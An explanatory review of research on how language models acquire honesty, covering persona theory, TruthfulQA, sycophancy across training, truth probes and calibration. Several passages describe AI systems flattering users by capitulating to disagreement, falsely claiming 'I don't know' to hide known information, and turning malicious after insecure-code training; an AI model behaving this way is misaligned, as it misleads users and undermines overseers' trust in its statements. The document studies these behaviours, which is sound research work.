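A newcomer could follow a norm without working out what it is by copying everything the others do. To check for this, Li and colleagues took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly and gave all the other characters an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every move. The model still scored 100% on six of the eight, so copying doesn't explain most of its success. On one of the other two, it treated the pauses as a rule about queueing and right of way.

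In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) found much more copying when the norms concerned writing. In their experiment, a newcomer joins a group of language models discussing hard exam questions. The group shares its reasoning only if the newcomer's messages follow a hidden norm, such as beginning with the invented word "gramblix". Otherwise it replies "No response." Newcomers given only a record of past discussions rarely followed the norm, even when the newcomer was a version of Claude Sonnet.

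The newcomers did better when Wynn and colleagues had a language model revise each message before it was sent. Some versions of this step first tried to state the norm. The most successful version only edited the message to match the style of the group's past messages, and it followed the norm about 61% of the time on average. So a model can follow a norm about wording fairly often by copying how past messages are worded, without stating the norm.

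This approach worked less well when individual members of the group also had quirks that nobody enforced. Newcomers that followed the real norm better also copied more of the quirks. In one case, the norm was to include a particular symbol, but the written guess listed that symbol, a second symbol and two irrelevant words as requirements, with an invented purpose for each. Children also copy pointless actions, but earlier research found that they copy fewer when copying has a downside.

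Wynn and colleagues tested whether models would do the same by limiting messages to 200 words and adding long-winded quirks, such as opening with a sonnet. With the strongest revising model, both norm-following and exam accuracy fell by more than half. Wynn and colleagues conclude that the models kept copying and ran out of room. This is plausible, but the drop in performance is only indirect evidence for it.

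These results don't necessarily contradict NormGym's. GPT-5.6 Sol is a stronger model than the ones Wynn and colleagues used for revising, and Li and colleagues' test for copying covered only norms it had already mastered. Jacniacki and Bilski (2026) also found differences between models with SCENE, a test that takes place in group chats where scripted members object to breaches of a hidden norm. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro adapted significantly more than the open models. The medium may matter too, since language models can easily reproduce habits of phrasing, and honest speech comes with many such habits.

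### From silly rules to honesty

The learning that NormGym tests differs from pretraining. The models it compares learn from what they observe within a single episode, and their parameters stay fixed, whereas pretraining changes the parameters over trillions of words. A model that ignores other characters' good conduct in a café might still have learned a great deal from other people's good conduct in text, because next-word prediction draws on every reply, including those that nobody objected to. Nobody rebukes a model during pretraining, so all the conduct and reactions it learns from are other people's.

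Honesty is also far more familiar than the norms in NormGym. A model that has read countless statements that people should be honest doesn't start with a prior of 0.2. Oldenburg and Tan suggest using language models to supply a learner's starting beliefs about norms, and work by Strimling and colleagues supports the idea that language models predict familiar norms well. A model's failure to discover that people in orange shirts sit at the top left is therefore weak evidence that it can't learn that people object to lying.

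The results are more relevant to the unstated details, such as how sure someone has to be before posting a dose on this forum. These vary between groups, so an assistant that joins a new one may have to work them out on the spot. NormGym makes this easier than it would be in real life, because sanctions are immediate and public, and only the norm is hidden from the newcomer. With honesty, what the speaker knew is usually hidden too, and people may discover a bluff months later or never. If the best tested model scores 55.3% when it can see everything relevant except the norm, there is little reason to expect it to learn a forum's standards of evidence from a few threads.

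A model may also infer a norm correctly but not be trained to follow it. In NormGym, the newcomer loses points for a violation. Pretraining has no such penalty and favours a model that can continue a bluffer's post as convincingly as the careful woman's, though training on people's reactions might change this.

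## Whose honesty does a model learn, and is it represented inside?

Pretraining text includes writing by careful scientists and by confident cranks, and a model has to predict both. A crank's next sentence is much easier to predict once it is clear that the writer is a crank, so training favours a model that infers what kind of person is writing and continues as that person would, rather than one that averages across writers. If this is right, a base model learns the honesty and dishonesty of many people, and the context determines which it reproduces.

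### Many speakers in one model

Jacob Andreas argued in *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) that a model can infer properties of whoever produced a text and use them to predict the next word. That same year, the pseudonymous writer janus described base models in the essay *Simulators* as simulators that can run many characters. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines such a character, or persona, as whatever stays the same across one speaker's documents, including traits, values and style. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends still has one persona, as long as the values behind both are consistent.

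*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) treats a base model as a mixture of personas. In symbols:

P(next words | text) = Σ P(persona | text) × P(next words | persona, text)

The sum runs over all the personas the model has learned. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of the people who answer dose questions on the parents' forum are careful and 40% are blusterers. Careful members post a dose without evidence 5% of the time, and blusterers do so 80% of the time. The model should then give an unsupported dose a probability of 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 35%. Now suppose a reply begins "Any idiot knows this", an opening that blusterers use ten times as often as careful members do. The chance that the writer is careful falls from 60% to 13%, and the probability of an unsupported dose doubles to 70%, even though the model's medical knowledge hasn't changed.

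### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) claim in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model learns in pretraining to simulate real people, fictional characters and AI systems, and that post-training gets it to speak with one voice by refining its picture of one character, the Assistant. On this view, most of what users see follows from that character's traits. Every example in post-training is evidence about who the Assistant is, so when developers reward a reply, the model moves towards the sort of character who would have given it. Marks, Lindsey and Olah all work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and they credit Andreas, janus and others with the underlying idea.

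Suppose a developer wants an assistant to keep its instructions confidential. It could train the assistant to answer questions about them with "I don't know" or with "I can't say". Both replies protect the secret, but "I don't know" is untrue. Grice drew the same contrast between openly opting out and quietly misleading. Marks and colleagues predict that rewarding "I don't know" would make the Assistant character more willing to lie, but they don't report an experiment on this.

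They cite several kinds of evidence. After researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, it wrote that the United States has 38 states, as though it were writing in the nineteenth century. Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" when explaining why humans crave sugar. A Claude model that ran a vending business told a customer it would deliver in person, wearing a navy blue blazer. A human shopkeeper might say that, but it is hard to see why anyone would have trained a model to say it.

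Some internal features become active when a model processes text about people being sycophantic or secretive, and injecting those features makes the Assistant behave the same way. Another internal pattern, the "Assistant axis", separates Assistant-like behaviour from other behaviour in post-trained models. It already exists in their base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional humans.

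Work outside Anthropic supports the claim that these representations come from pretraining. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, could detect emotion in base models as accurately as in post-trained ones. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for four traits in OLMo-3 7B, an open model whose developers published saved copies (checkpoints) from throughout its training. For each trait, they had the model write text that expressed the trait and text that expressed its opposite, then took the difference between the average activations. Adding this difference to the model's activations while it wrote something else made the trait stronger. The method worked from about 0.22% of the way through pretraining, and differences computed from early checkpoints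 still steered the finished assistant. The four traits were evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humor, so honesty itself remains untested.

The persona account is flexible enough to explain many results after the fact. Models that learn to write insecure code can turn malicious in unrelated conversations, and the account's explanation is that someone who slips in vulnerabilities is probably malicious. But most insecure code comes from careless programmers, so the account could also have explained the models staying benign. It would be harder to explain both the bird-name result and its opposite. Predictions made in advance, such as the one about "I don't know", would test the account better than any of these results.

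Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the Assistant persona explains. At one extreme, the underlying model is like an operating system that runs the character and has no aims of its own. At the other, it has alien goals and uses the character as a mask. One of their results doesn't fit the simplest version of the operating-system view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a user's message in which a coin flip would decide between a probability exercise, which it likes, and planning to poison a water supply, which it dislikes. It wrote that the coin landed on the side of the exercise 88% of the time and on the other side 1% of the time. Over many variants of the test, its base model was usually close to even. The Assistant's preferences had somehow affected text that was supposed to be the user's.

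Post-training also creates a few features that the base model lacks, including some that concern responses to false information. Post-training may therefore affect honesty by doing more than selecting a character the base model had already learned.

### Falsehoods learned by imitation

If context determines which kind of writer a model imitates, then a question discussed mostly by people with false beliefs should get a false answer. TruthfulQA, a benchmark by Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans (2021), consists of questions that many people answer wrongly, such as whether blood type affects personality. Lin and her co-authors found that models repeated human falsehoods, and that larger models were generally less truthful. Larger models are better at imitating text, including the popular errors in it. A follow-up by Wei and colleagues found that truthfulness rose again beyond a certain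 model size.

TruthfulQA matters today mainly as the first clear demonstration of this problem. Its answers have been public since 2021, so newer models may have trained on them, and a high score no longer shows that a model has resisted a popular error. Many of its questions also rest on a false assumption, so "no" is often the right answer. Researchers still draw test material from it. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) turned its reference answers into claims for a model to judge true or false.

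### Can a model form a truthful persona?

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, used TruthfulQA to study how a model could learn to tell truth from falsehood in unlabeled text. Although no single source is right about everything, sources such as the BBC and the *New York Times* share beliefs and a writing style, so a model might group them into one truthful persona. It could then apply what it learned about their reliability to topics on which it had seen text from only some of them.

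If so, the model should settle on a persona while reading the question, before it answers. Joshi and colleagues gave TruthfulQA questions to Alpaca, a small post-trained model, and recorded its activations as it read them. They trained probes on half the questions to predict whether Alpaca's answer would be truthful, and tested them on the other half. The best probe reached an F1 score (a measure that allows for unequal classes) of about 65%, and accuracy of up to about 70%. That is a modest result, since Alpaca answered about six in ten questions untruthfully, so always predicting an untruthful answer would have been about 60% accurate. Still, the probes did better as Alpaca read more of the question, and they beat chance in five of the six largest topics.

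Next they trained Alpaca further on truthful answers to 80% of the questions and tested it on the rest, which concerned unrelated facts. They trained another copy on untruthful answers and, as a control, two more on ordinary question-and-answer collections, TriviaQA and MS MARCO. The table gives the percentage of truthful answers.

| Further training | TruthfulQA, judged by a model | TruthfulQA, judged by people | Other misconceptions, judged by people |
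|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0 | 31.7 | 54.2 |
| Truthful answers | 74.4 | 58.0 | 59.4 |
| Untruthful answers | 9.8 | 6.7 | 30.7 |
| TriviaQA | 24.4 | 15.2 | 45.3 |
| MS MARCO | 37.8 | 21.3 | 49.2 |

Learning that blood type doesn't shape personality can't teach a model anything about climate, so something more general must have changed. Training on 20% of the questions worked as well as training on 80%, so the change also happened quickly. Both facts fit the idea that Alpaca already had a truthful persona and only had to use it more. But on the other set of misconceptions, the gain was about five points, within the margin of error of roughly ten. Some of the improvement on TruthfulQA may therefore have come from a habit that suits TruthfulQA, such as contradicting the question. The harm from untruthful training carried over more clearly.

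#### An arithmetic world with liars

These tests can't show that the persona came from the structure of the training text, because nobody controlled the text Alpaca was trained on. So Joshi and colleagues also trained very small models from scratch on invented arithmetic. Each equation in the training text begins with the name of its "author", and each operator has a true and a false meaning. For example, a symbol's true meaning might be addition and its false meaning subtraction, so applying it to 3 and 2 would give 5 if used truly and 1 if used falsely. Some authors mostly use the true meanings and others mostly use the false ones.

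In one version of the text, authors A and B were reliable on every operator and C and D were unreliable on every operator. In the other, each author was reliable on a different set of operators, so the text contained many true equations but no group of authors who were truthful on every operator. Probes were tested on predicting whether the model would answer truthfully on operators they hadn't been trained on. The probes did better, and their results varied less, when the text had a consistently truthful group.

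A further experiment withheld one of four operators from some authors, including author G, who had been truthful on the other three. When the training text contained a truthful group, the model predicted that G would be truthful on the fourth as well. Without that group, it predicted that G would be wrong, because the author who most resembled G had been wrong on that operator. The training text included every operator's true meaning in both cases, but without the truthful group the model had no reason to connect an author's accuracy on one subject with accuracy on another.

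By analogy, a model could learn from a corpus that careful people tend to be careful about everything, but only if this is roughly true of the people who wrote it and something in the text indicates which of them are careful. The author's name did this in the arithmetic world, but in real text the only clue may be tone.

Joshi and colleagues raise this doubt themselves. They say their experiments show only that some features let a model group truthful sources, and that we can't conclude models have robustly learned truthfulness without knowing what those features are and whether they are spurious. They suggest that the signal in the questions probably reflects style or false assumptions. A model that relied on style would rate a well-edited falsehood as more truthful than a true statement full of spelling mistakes.

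Even a perfect version of this persona would be truthful but not necessarily honest, because Joshi and colleagues count text as truthful when it agrees with most experts, regardless of what the writer believes.

### Do base models flatter the user?

Flattery is easier to connect with honesty, because a flatterer isn't being candid, whether or not the flattery is true. Researchers call it sycophancy, and they often blame post-training, since human raters tend to prefer replies that match their own views. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic reported it in base models too. In their test, a user describes themselves briefly and then asks a multiple-choice question, such as whether most research in their field is on the wrong track. Anthropic's base models often picked the answer that such a user would favour, and larger models did so more often than smaller ones.

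The blogger nostalgebraist found this hard to believe, since a base model has no obvious reason to expect a character labelled "Assistant" to agree with everyone. *openai base models are not sycophantic at any size* (2023) reports the results of running one of the tests on OpenAI's models. The base models davinci and davinci-002 agreed with the user 53.7% and 53.5% of the time, where 50% would mean no tendency to agree. A reader noticed that the prompts left out the phrase "I believe the best answer is". With it added, the rates were 56.7% and 52.6%. Some of OpenAI's post-trained models were sycophantic.

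A base model may also agree with an opinion because it is accurately predicting the reply, not because it is flattering anyone, since people who post an opinion often get replies from others who share it. To tell flattery from accurate prediction, a test needs a question the model would otherwise answer differently, so that agreeing means giving up that answer.

Huang and Cai tested whether a model drops its verdict when a user disagrees. They wrote the model's first verdict for it, on cases such as a person who bakes peanuts into cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. The user then either disagrees, for instance by saying "I've thought about it and I'm fairly confident this was acceptable", or makes a neutral remark, and the model gives a second verdict. They defined capitulation as how much more likely the model is to drop its first verdict after the opposing opinion than after the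 neutral remark. For Hermes-3, a post-trained model, the opposing opinion raised the chance of a switch on the peanut case from 0.12 to 0.94.

They measured this at 741 checkpoints from 30 open models, and in most of them capitulation appeared before post-training. When it appeared depended on the model:

- In OLMo-3 7B it jumped from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps, just as the developers added text containing instructions and responses late in pretraining.
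- In K2-Horizon 3.7B it was present at the first checkpoint they could measure.
- In Apertus 8B it stayed low throughout pretraining, ending at 0.10, and rose to 0.27 when post-training began with example answers.

These results suggest that Perez and nostalgebraist could both have been right about the models they tested. "Base model" refers to a stage of training, and models at that stage can differ in what they have read. A model whose pretraining text includes many conversations with obliging assistants may learn to be obliging before it is trained as an assistant. This can't be the whole explanation, since Apertus also had some instruction-style text in pretraining and didn't yield much.

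These numbers have two caveats. Near the end of its main pretraining stage, OLMo-3 7B abandoned 46% of the planted verdicts after a neutral remark, so it was barely committed to them. Because Huang and Cai planted both right and wrong verdicts, some of the "capitulation" was the model correcting a mistake. They also describe a separate study in which base models mostly kept their own correct answers when a user simply challenged them, while post-trained models gave them up.

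Post-training raised or lowered capitulation by a median of only 0.11, but it largely determined which questions a model yielded on. The base model's behaviour predicted very little of this pattern, while the model's second-to-last stage of post-training predicted most of it. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) likewise found that sycophancy was well established by the time models had trained on example answers, and that later training on human preferences often added little. In all three models it examined, the four datasets with the strongest signs of sycophancy were collections of example answers. Developers chose those examples, so they, rather than the anonymous public or the human raters, are responsible for part of the flattery.

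### How to look for truth inside a model

All of this evidence concerns what models say, or will say, whereas a truth probe tests whether a model's activations distinguish true statements from false ones. Researchers feed the model many statements they have labelled true or false, record the activations at one layer, and fit a linear classifier to them. The classifier defines a direction in the space of activations, with true statements further along it than false ones. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe by Bürger and colleagues that used activations from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B to classify new statements with 94% accuracy.

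Labels limit such a probe to facts that people have already checked. Burns and colleagues avoided them with contrast-consistent search, which, as *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) explains, relies only on logical consistency. Each statement S comes with its negation. The method looks for a probe p, with values between 0 and 1, that minimises

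(p(S) − (1 − p(not S)))² + min(p(S), p(not S))²

averaged over all the pairs. The left-hand part requires the two values to add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The right-hand part stops the probe from scoring everything 0.5. With this method, Burns and colleagues could often recover the right answer even when the model gave a wrong one.

However, the formula contains no term for truth, so any property that one half of each pair has and the other lacks, such as being what most people would say, would satisfy it equally well.

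Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark later found that, in large enough models, true and false statements about simple facts separate along a line, and that a probe trained on one subject often works on others. Training produces this direction, and the probe could not produce it alone. When *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers, probes scored between 0.50 and 0.58, where 0.5 is guessing, compared with 1.0 for the real weights.

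### Why pretraining might produce a truth direction

Next-word prediction doesn't reward truth as such, so it is odd that a truth direction forms at all. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose that it forms because false statements tend to appear near other false statements. Someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax may go on to write that the Earth is flat. A model that registers the first statement as false can better predict the second.

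They tested the idea on an artificial language. Each text has two facts, such as "France's capital: Paris. Churchill's nationality: British." With probability ρ both are right, and otherwise random answers replace both. A model that has memorised the facts but ignores whether the first one was right can do no better than expect the right second answer with a probability of about ρ. A model that checks the first fact knows which kind of text it is reading. When there are very many possible answers, checking reduces its average prediction error by

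H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ) bits.

That is a full bit if half the texts are false but only 0.08 bits if 1% are, yet a truth direction still formed at 1%. The small model had memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches of training. The truth direction appeared suddenly at about 7,500, when the model also became less confident after a false first fact. When every text was true, keeping track of truth would not have helped with prediction, and no direction formed in the models that Ravfogel and colleagues trained in full.

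Llama-3-8B behaves somewhat as the theory predicts. It was about 4.5 times less likely to complete a factual sentence correctly after false sentences than after true ones. Pushing its activations along the truth direction tended to partly reverse this effect. A persona account would also predict these results, but here the only clue is that the sentences are false, since their style doesn't differ.

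The evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is weaker. Ravfogel and colleagues used news articles in which annotators had marked each event as certainly true or certainly false, and found that two "false" events appeared in the same article about twice as often as expected by chance. But the labels record whether the article presents an event as having happened. An accurate report that a bank did not close would be labeled "false", so the clustering may show only that some articles contain more denials than others.

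### What truth probes may be tracking instead

In the artificial language, the "true" answer for each subject is the one that appears most often. Ravfogel and colleagues accept that probes in real models also find roughly this, agreement with most of the training text. That is close enough to truth for capital cities, but it might not be for claims that link blood type to personality.

Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested whether base models follow truth or plausibility. They gave the models labelled examples in which the two agree, such as the false and implausible claim that the Renaissance began in Japan. Then they asked about surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year, and about common misconceptions. As pretraining went on, the OLMo-3 models switched back and forth between following truth and following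 plausibility, though their scores on ordinary tests stayed stable. A model can therefore be able to follow truth and still follow plausibility instead. The study tested the models' answers, not probes, but it shows that obvious examples can easily fail to distinguish truth from plausibility, and most probes are trained on such examples.

Results from role-play suggest the same thing. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) scaled their probe's scores so that the average false statement in its training data was at 0 and the average true one at 1. They then scored false claims that people once believed, such as that an invisible ether carries light. After the researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B to speak as figures from the past, these claims averaged 0.43. The training had added only 0.05, so the average before it was about 0.38. That is surprisingly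 high for false claims, unless the probe responds partly to how often people have asserted something. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that a probe may track coherence or how likely a statement is to appear.

Probes can also fail for more ordinary reasons. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) found that superficial rewording of the statements makes probes worse, even for questions the model answers correctly, and that larger models may be no more robust. *Not One Belief* (2026) warns that a probe can learn the task itself instead of revealing what the model represents. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) answers its title question "Mostly Not" and reports that a standard way of computing the direction mostly picks up whether a text is an answer, rather than whether the answer is correct.

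The probes do seem to detect something, since they transfer across many subjects, they fail on models with random weights, and shifting a model's activations along the direction they find changes its answers. Most likely, pretraining produces a representation of what the corpus treats as true, which is reliable for simple, common facts and doubtful where popular belief differs from the truth.

### From truth to honest speech

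Like a liar, a model can say something false while still representing the truth internally. In Sturgeon and colleagues' role-play experiments, prompting made Llama 3.3 70B take on a historical identity in every test. It would assert what the character believed, yet the reading from its truth probe barely changed. When challenged, the version trained on examples of the character's speech defended the character's beliefs only 14% of the time. A deeper form of character training raised this to 62% and shifted the probe reading more, though still only by 0.12. In the arithmetic experiment, probes could read both the true and the false answer from the model's activations, whichever author it was imitating. The model seemed to compute both answers and then give the one that suited the author.

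Representing an honest speaker takes more than this, because the model has to keep track of what the speaker believes. A truth probe should give a sincere mistake and a lie equally low scores. Base models can evidently follow a speaker's beliefs to some extent. Marks and colleagues gave the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start of a story in which Linda asks an ex-colleague, David, to recommend her for a job. In the model's continuation, David secretly wants the job himself and writes her a lukewarm reference. The model had to separate what David knew from what he let Linda believe. One story doesn't show how reliably models do this.

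Base models also seem to represent what people think of such conduct. Work on earlier models, including BERT, found a "moral direction" that orders phrases from things one should do to things one shouldn't, roughly as people would rate them. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei drew moral judgements from four base models without human labels (*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, 2026). Their method searches for true-or-false labels that don't contradict one another and that the model can easily predict from each other. The labels agreed with people's at least 81% of the time on a collection of everyday judgements, although the smallest Llama model had been barely better than chance when asked directly. On common-sense cases, one model's agreement rose from 67% to 96%.

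That is good evidence that the judgements were already in the model. But the score measures agreement with crowdworkers, and a direction that orders phrases by approval may only reflect which words people use when they disapprove. A single ranking of acts from good to bad also can't determine when staying silent out of kindness becomes misleading. Alizadeh and colleagues' models judged other people's conduct, and having a moral direction or giving correct verdicts doesn't imply that a model will be honest in its own statements.

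A model is disposed to speak honestly only if what it says depends on what it represents as true, and this must hold for the persona that is speaking. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) uses the model's "default belief" as a reference point, defined as the position the ordinary assistant takes consistently when it has no incentive to lie. The researchers ask each question five times and keep only the questions that the assistant answers both consistently and correctly. A contrary answer given in another role then counts as a lie. This definition is workable, but it assumes the assistant is honest, so it can't be used to detect a falsehood that the assistant tells consistently.

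Marks and colleagues describe how a model might give a false answer without simulating a liar. Suppose a base model has learned two personas: Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers then train the model to be knowledgeable about everything except the 2024 Olympics, which it must deny knowing about. It might learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or it might simulate Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob sincerely doesn't know who won, so a probe that had learned to recognise lying characters might detect nothing wrong, even though the user would get a false "I don't know" from a system that has the answer.

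## Why does a model that can gauge its own doubt still guess?

A language model asked for an obscure fact may confidently give a wrong answer when the honest reply would be "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for co-author Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because his birthday is in autumn. Researchers call plausible falsehoods like these hallucinations.

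If the model had learned the date, it would probably have given the same one each time. The variation in its answers is therefore a sign of doubt, even though no single answer shows any. In base models this kind of doubt is fairly accurate, so a model must guess for some reason other than lacking information about what it doesn't know.

### Early evidence

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it gets 70% of questions right when its confidence is 70%. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested calibration at Anthropic on base models with up to 52 billion parameters. They used multiple-choice questions with lettered options and took the probability the model gave each letter as its confidence in that option. The largest models were well calibrated across a wide range of subjects. Calibration improved with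 model size and when the prompt included worked examples.

When the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration got worse. Lettered options avoid a problem with open questions, where "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" are the same answer but split the probability between them.

For open questions, Kadavath and colleagues had the model propose an answer, then reread it and give the probability that it was true. This worked reasonably well, and better when the model also saw several of its other attempts. They then trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer correctly. The predictions were good for the kinds of question the models were trained on. Models trained only on trivia could partly predict which arithmetic and coding problems they would solve, but their confidence on those problems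 was poorly calibrated.

Such a predictor might learn only which questions are hard in general. To check, the researchers compared two models of similar ability that were pretrained on different text. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's, which is modest evidence that the predictions reflect what each model has learned.

### Confidence in an answer's meaning

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extended the test to open questions without asking the model to assess itself. Their measure, semantic confidence, takes three steps:

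1. Ask the same question 50 times, drawing each answer at random according to the model's own probabilities.
2. Group the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. A second language model does this where simple text matching won't do.
3. Take the largest group as the model's answer, and its share of the 50 as the model's confidence.

Suppose a user asks a base model 50 times which year a small town's bridge opened, and 30 of the answers mean 1931. The model's answer is 1931, and its semantic confidence is 60%. The model is calibrated if its most common answer is right on 60% of the questions where its confidence is 60%.

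Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 of these tests on models from several families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions covered school and competition mathematics, trivia, and facts chosen for their difficulty. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered immediately, whether in a word or a full sentence. Models with under a billion parameters were calibrated about as well as the largest. A small model gets many more questions wrong, but its answers also vary more, so its confidence is correspondingly lower.

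### Why next-word training produces calibration

Nobody trained these models to be calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation is that a miscalibrated model leaves an easy improvement unused. Pretraining reduces a model's prediction error, which is larger the less probability the model gave to the text that actually came next. Suppose a model has 70% confidence on a certain set of questions but is right on only 60% of them. Counting only the choice between its leading answer and all the others, its average error is

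−0.6 log₂ 0.7 − 0.4 log₂ 0.3 ≈ 1.004 bits.

If it moved ten percentage points from the leading answer to the others whenever its confidence was 70%, the error would fall to

−0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 log₂ 0.4 ≈ 0.971 bits.

The reduction in error is small, but one simple rule achieves it on every such question, so the model should learn that rule in training. An underconfident model could reduce its error in a similar way by moving probability in the other direction. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no correction of this kind would reduce its error.

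The rest of the explanation is less certain, and they call the whole mechanism a conjecture. It assumes that pretraining makes every improvement that is easy to learn, and that this correction is one of them. The second assumption isn't obvious, because the model writes one word at a time. To make "1931" less likely, it has to adjust its first word, so it must already be able to predict how often it would give each answer, even if it hasn't learned when the bridge opened.

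The researchers tested this last requirement on mathematics questions by training a small add-on to several base models. The add-on had to predict the distribution of the model's answers from the question alone. Models that learned to do this accurately also tended to be well calibrated.

The theory covers only questions that resemble the pretraining text, so Nakkiran and colleagues say that miscalibration on TruthfulQA, a collection of questions about popular misconceptions, would be consistent with the theory. A model that has read the same error many times may repeat it in all 50 answers. Kadavath and colleagues' models were well calibrated even on TruthfulQA, but they could see the correct answer among the lettered options.

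### What post-training and reasoning change

Reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers gives a model no reason to keep its answers in proportion to its doubt. Suppose the model's probabilities for the bridge are accurate: 60% for 1931, 25% for 1932 and 15% for 1913. If it draws its answer at random according to these probabilities, it will be right 0.6² + 0.25² + 0.15² = 44.5% of the time. If it always says 1931, it will be right 60% of the time. Training therefore pushes it towards saying 1931 in all 50 attempts. Its semantic confidence would then be 100%, but its accuracy would still be 60%.

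Nakkiran and colleagues found that many post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence. Their clearest comparison used three versions of Mistral-7B, a small open model. The base version and a version trained further on example answers were both fairly well calibrated. A third version was much worse calibrated. It had also gone through direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour the preferred reply in each pair. The theory predicts this difference, because training on example answers minimizes the same kind of prediction error as pretraining.

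The damage to calibration may be partly superficial. Kadavath and colleagues found that their reinforcement-trained models also looked miscalibrated. A single adjustment to how strongly the probabilities favoured the top option largely corrected this. In those models, the training seems to have exaggerated the differences in probability between options without scrambling their order.

Step-by-step reasoning also made calibration worse, mainly in mathematics. A model that reasons this way can't predict its final answer before working through the problem, so it lacks the information needed for the correction. The base models that reasoned were underconfident. On the school mathematics problems, their most common answer was almost always right, but it made up a much smaller share of the 50 attempts than its accuracy warranted. Post-trained models that reasoned were underconfident on the school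 problems and overconfident on the competition problems.

### Using a base model to check an assistant

If base models are better calibrated than the assistants built from them, they might be used to check the assistants' confidence. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an assistant's answer to its base model and uses the average probability that the base model assigns to each word as the confidence. It compares this with the assistant's own probabilities for the same words. The table gives the calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points) for TriviaQA and for SQuAD, the question set where the assistants' own probabilities were furthest off.

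| Assistant | TriviaQA, own confidence | TriviaQA, base model's | SQuAD, own confidence | SQuAD, base model's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17 | 3 | 53 | 30 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 34 | 11 | 60 | 32 |
| Olmo2 7B | 21 | 3 | 45 | 21 |

The method reduced calibration error by an average of 42.9% across five sets of questions, compared with the best alternatives that need no labelled answers. But an error of 30 points on SQuAD would still mislead people.

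Another version uses less compute because it doesn't run the base model. It estimates the base model's final-layer activations by applying a linear transformation to the assistant's, and it reduced the error by 35.3%. So the assistant's activations still contain much of the information that the base model's confidence depends on, even though the assistant's own probabilities no longer reflect it.

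Tan and colleagues also examined Olmo2 after each stage of its post-training and found that every stage made calibration worse, including training on example answers, which did little harm in the Mistral comparison. The two studies measure different things, because an average over words also depends on how the model phrases its answer.

The approach failed on models trained to reason at length. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) had the base versions of five Qwen3 models score the answers of their reasoning versions. They measured how often a correct answer scored higher than a wrong one, where 50% is chance. For the largest model, the figure was 51% when the base version scored only the final answer and 43% when it also scored the reasoning. They suggest that long reasoning looks too different from what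 the base model has learned to predict, and that the reasoning model can solve problems its base model can't.

This doesn't contradict Nakkiran and colleagues, who tested base models on their own answers. A base model's doubt is about its own abilities, so it is a poor guide to those of an assistant that can do much more.

The reasoning models still contained usable information about their uncertainty. When Zollo and colleagues drew 100 further answers from the same Qwen3 model and measured how many agreed with the first, correct answers scored higher than wrong ones 82% of the time. They then trained a simple predictor that used the model's activations after a single answer. They trained it on whether pairs of answers to the same question agreed, without labels showing which answers were right. Across nine models and five sets of questions, the predictor's average calibration error was about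 8 points, compared with about 20 for the models' word probabilities.

### Why doubt doesn't become "I don't know"

All these methods estimate a model's doubt from many answers, or from probabilities and activations that a user never sees. A user gets one answer, and pretraining does little to make a base model express doubt in it.

Suppose that when people online answer questions like the one about the bridge, 98% of their replies give a year and 2% say "I don't know". A model that imitates them perfectly, with the same 60/25/15 division over the years, will produce:

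| Reply | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1931 | 58.8% |
| 1932 | 24.5% |
| 1913 | 14.7% |
| "I don't know" | 2.0% |

The model would say "I don't know" 2% of the time whether it were 99% sure of one year or had no idea and spread its probability evenly over a century. Its doubt affects which year it gives, but whether it gives one at all depends on what the writers did. Although the model is well calibrated, a single answer drawn from it is wrong more than half the time and is almost never "I don't know".

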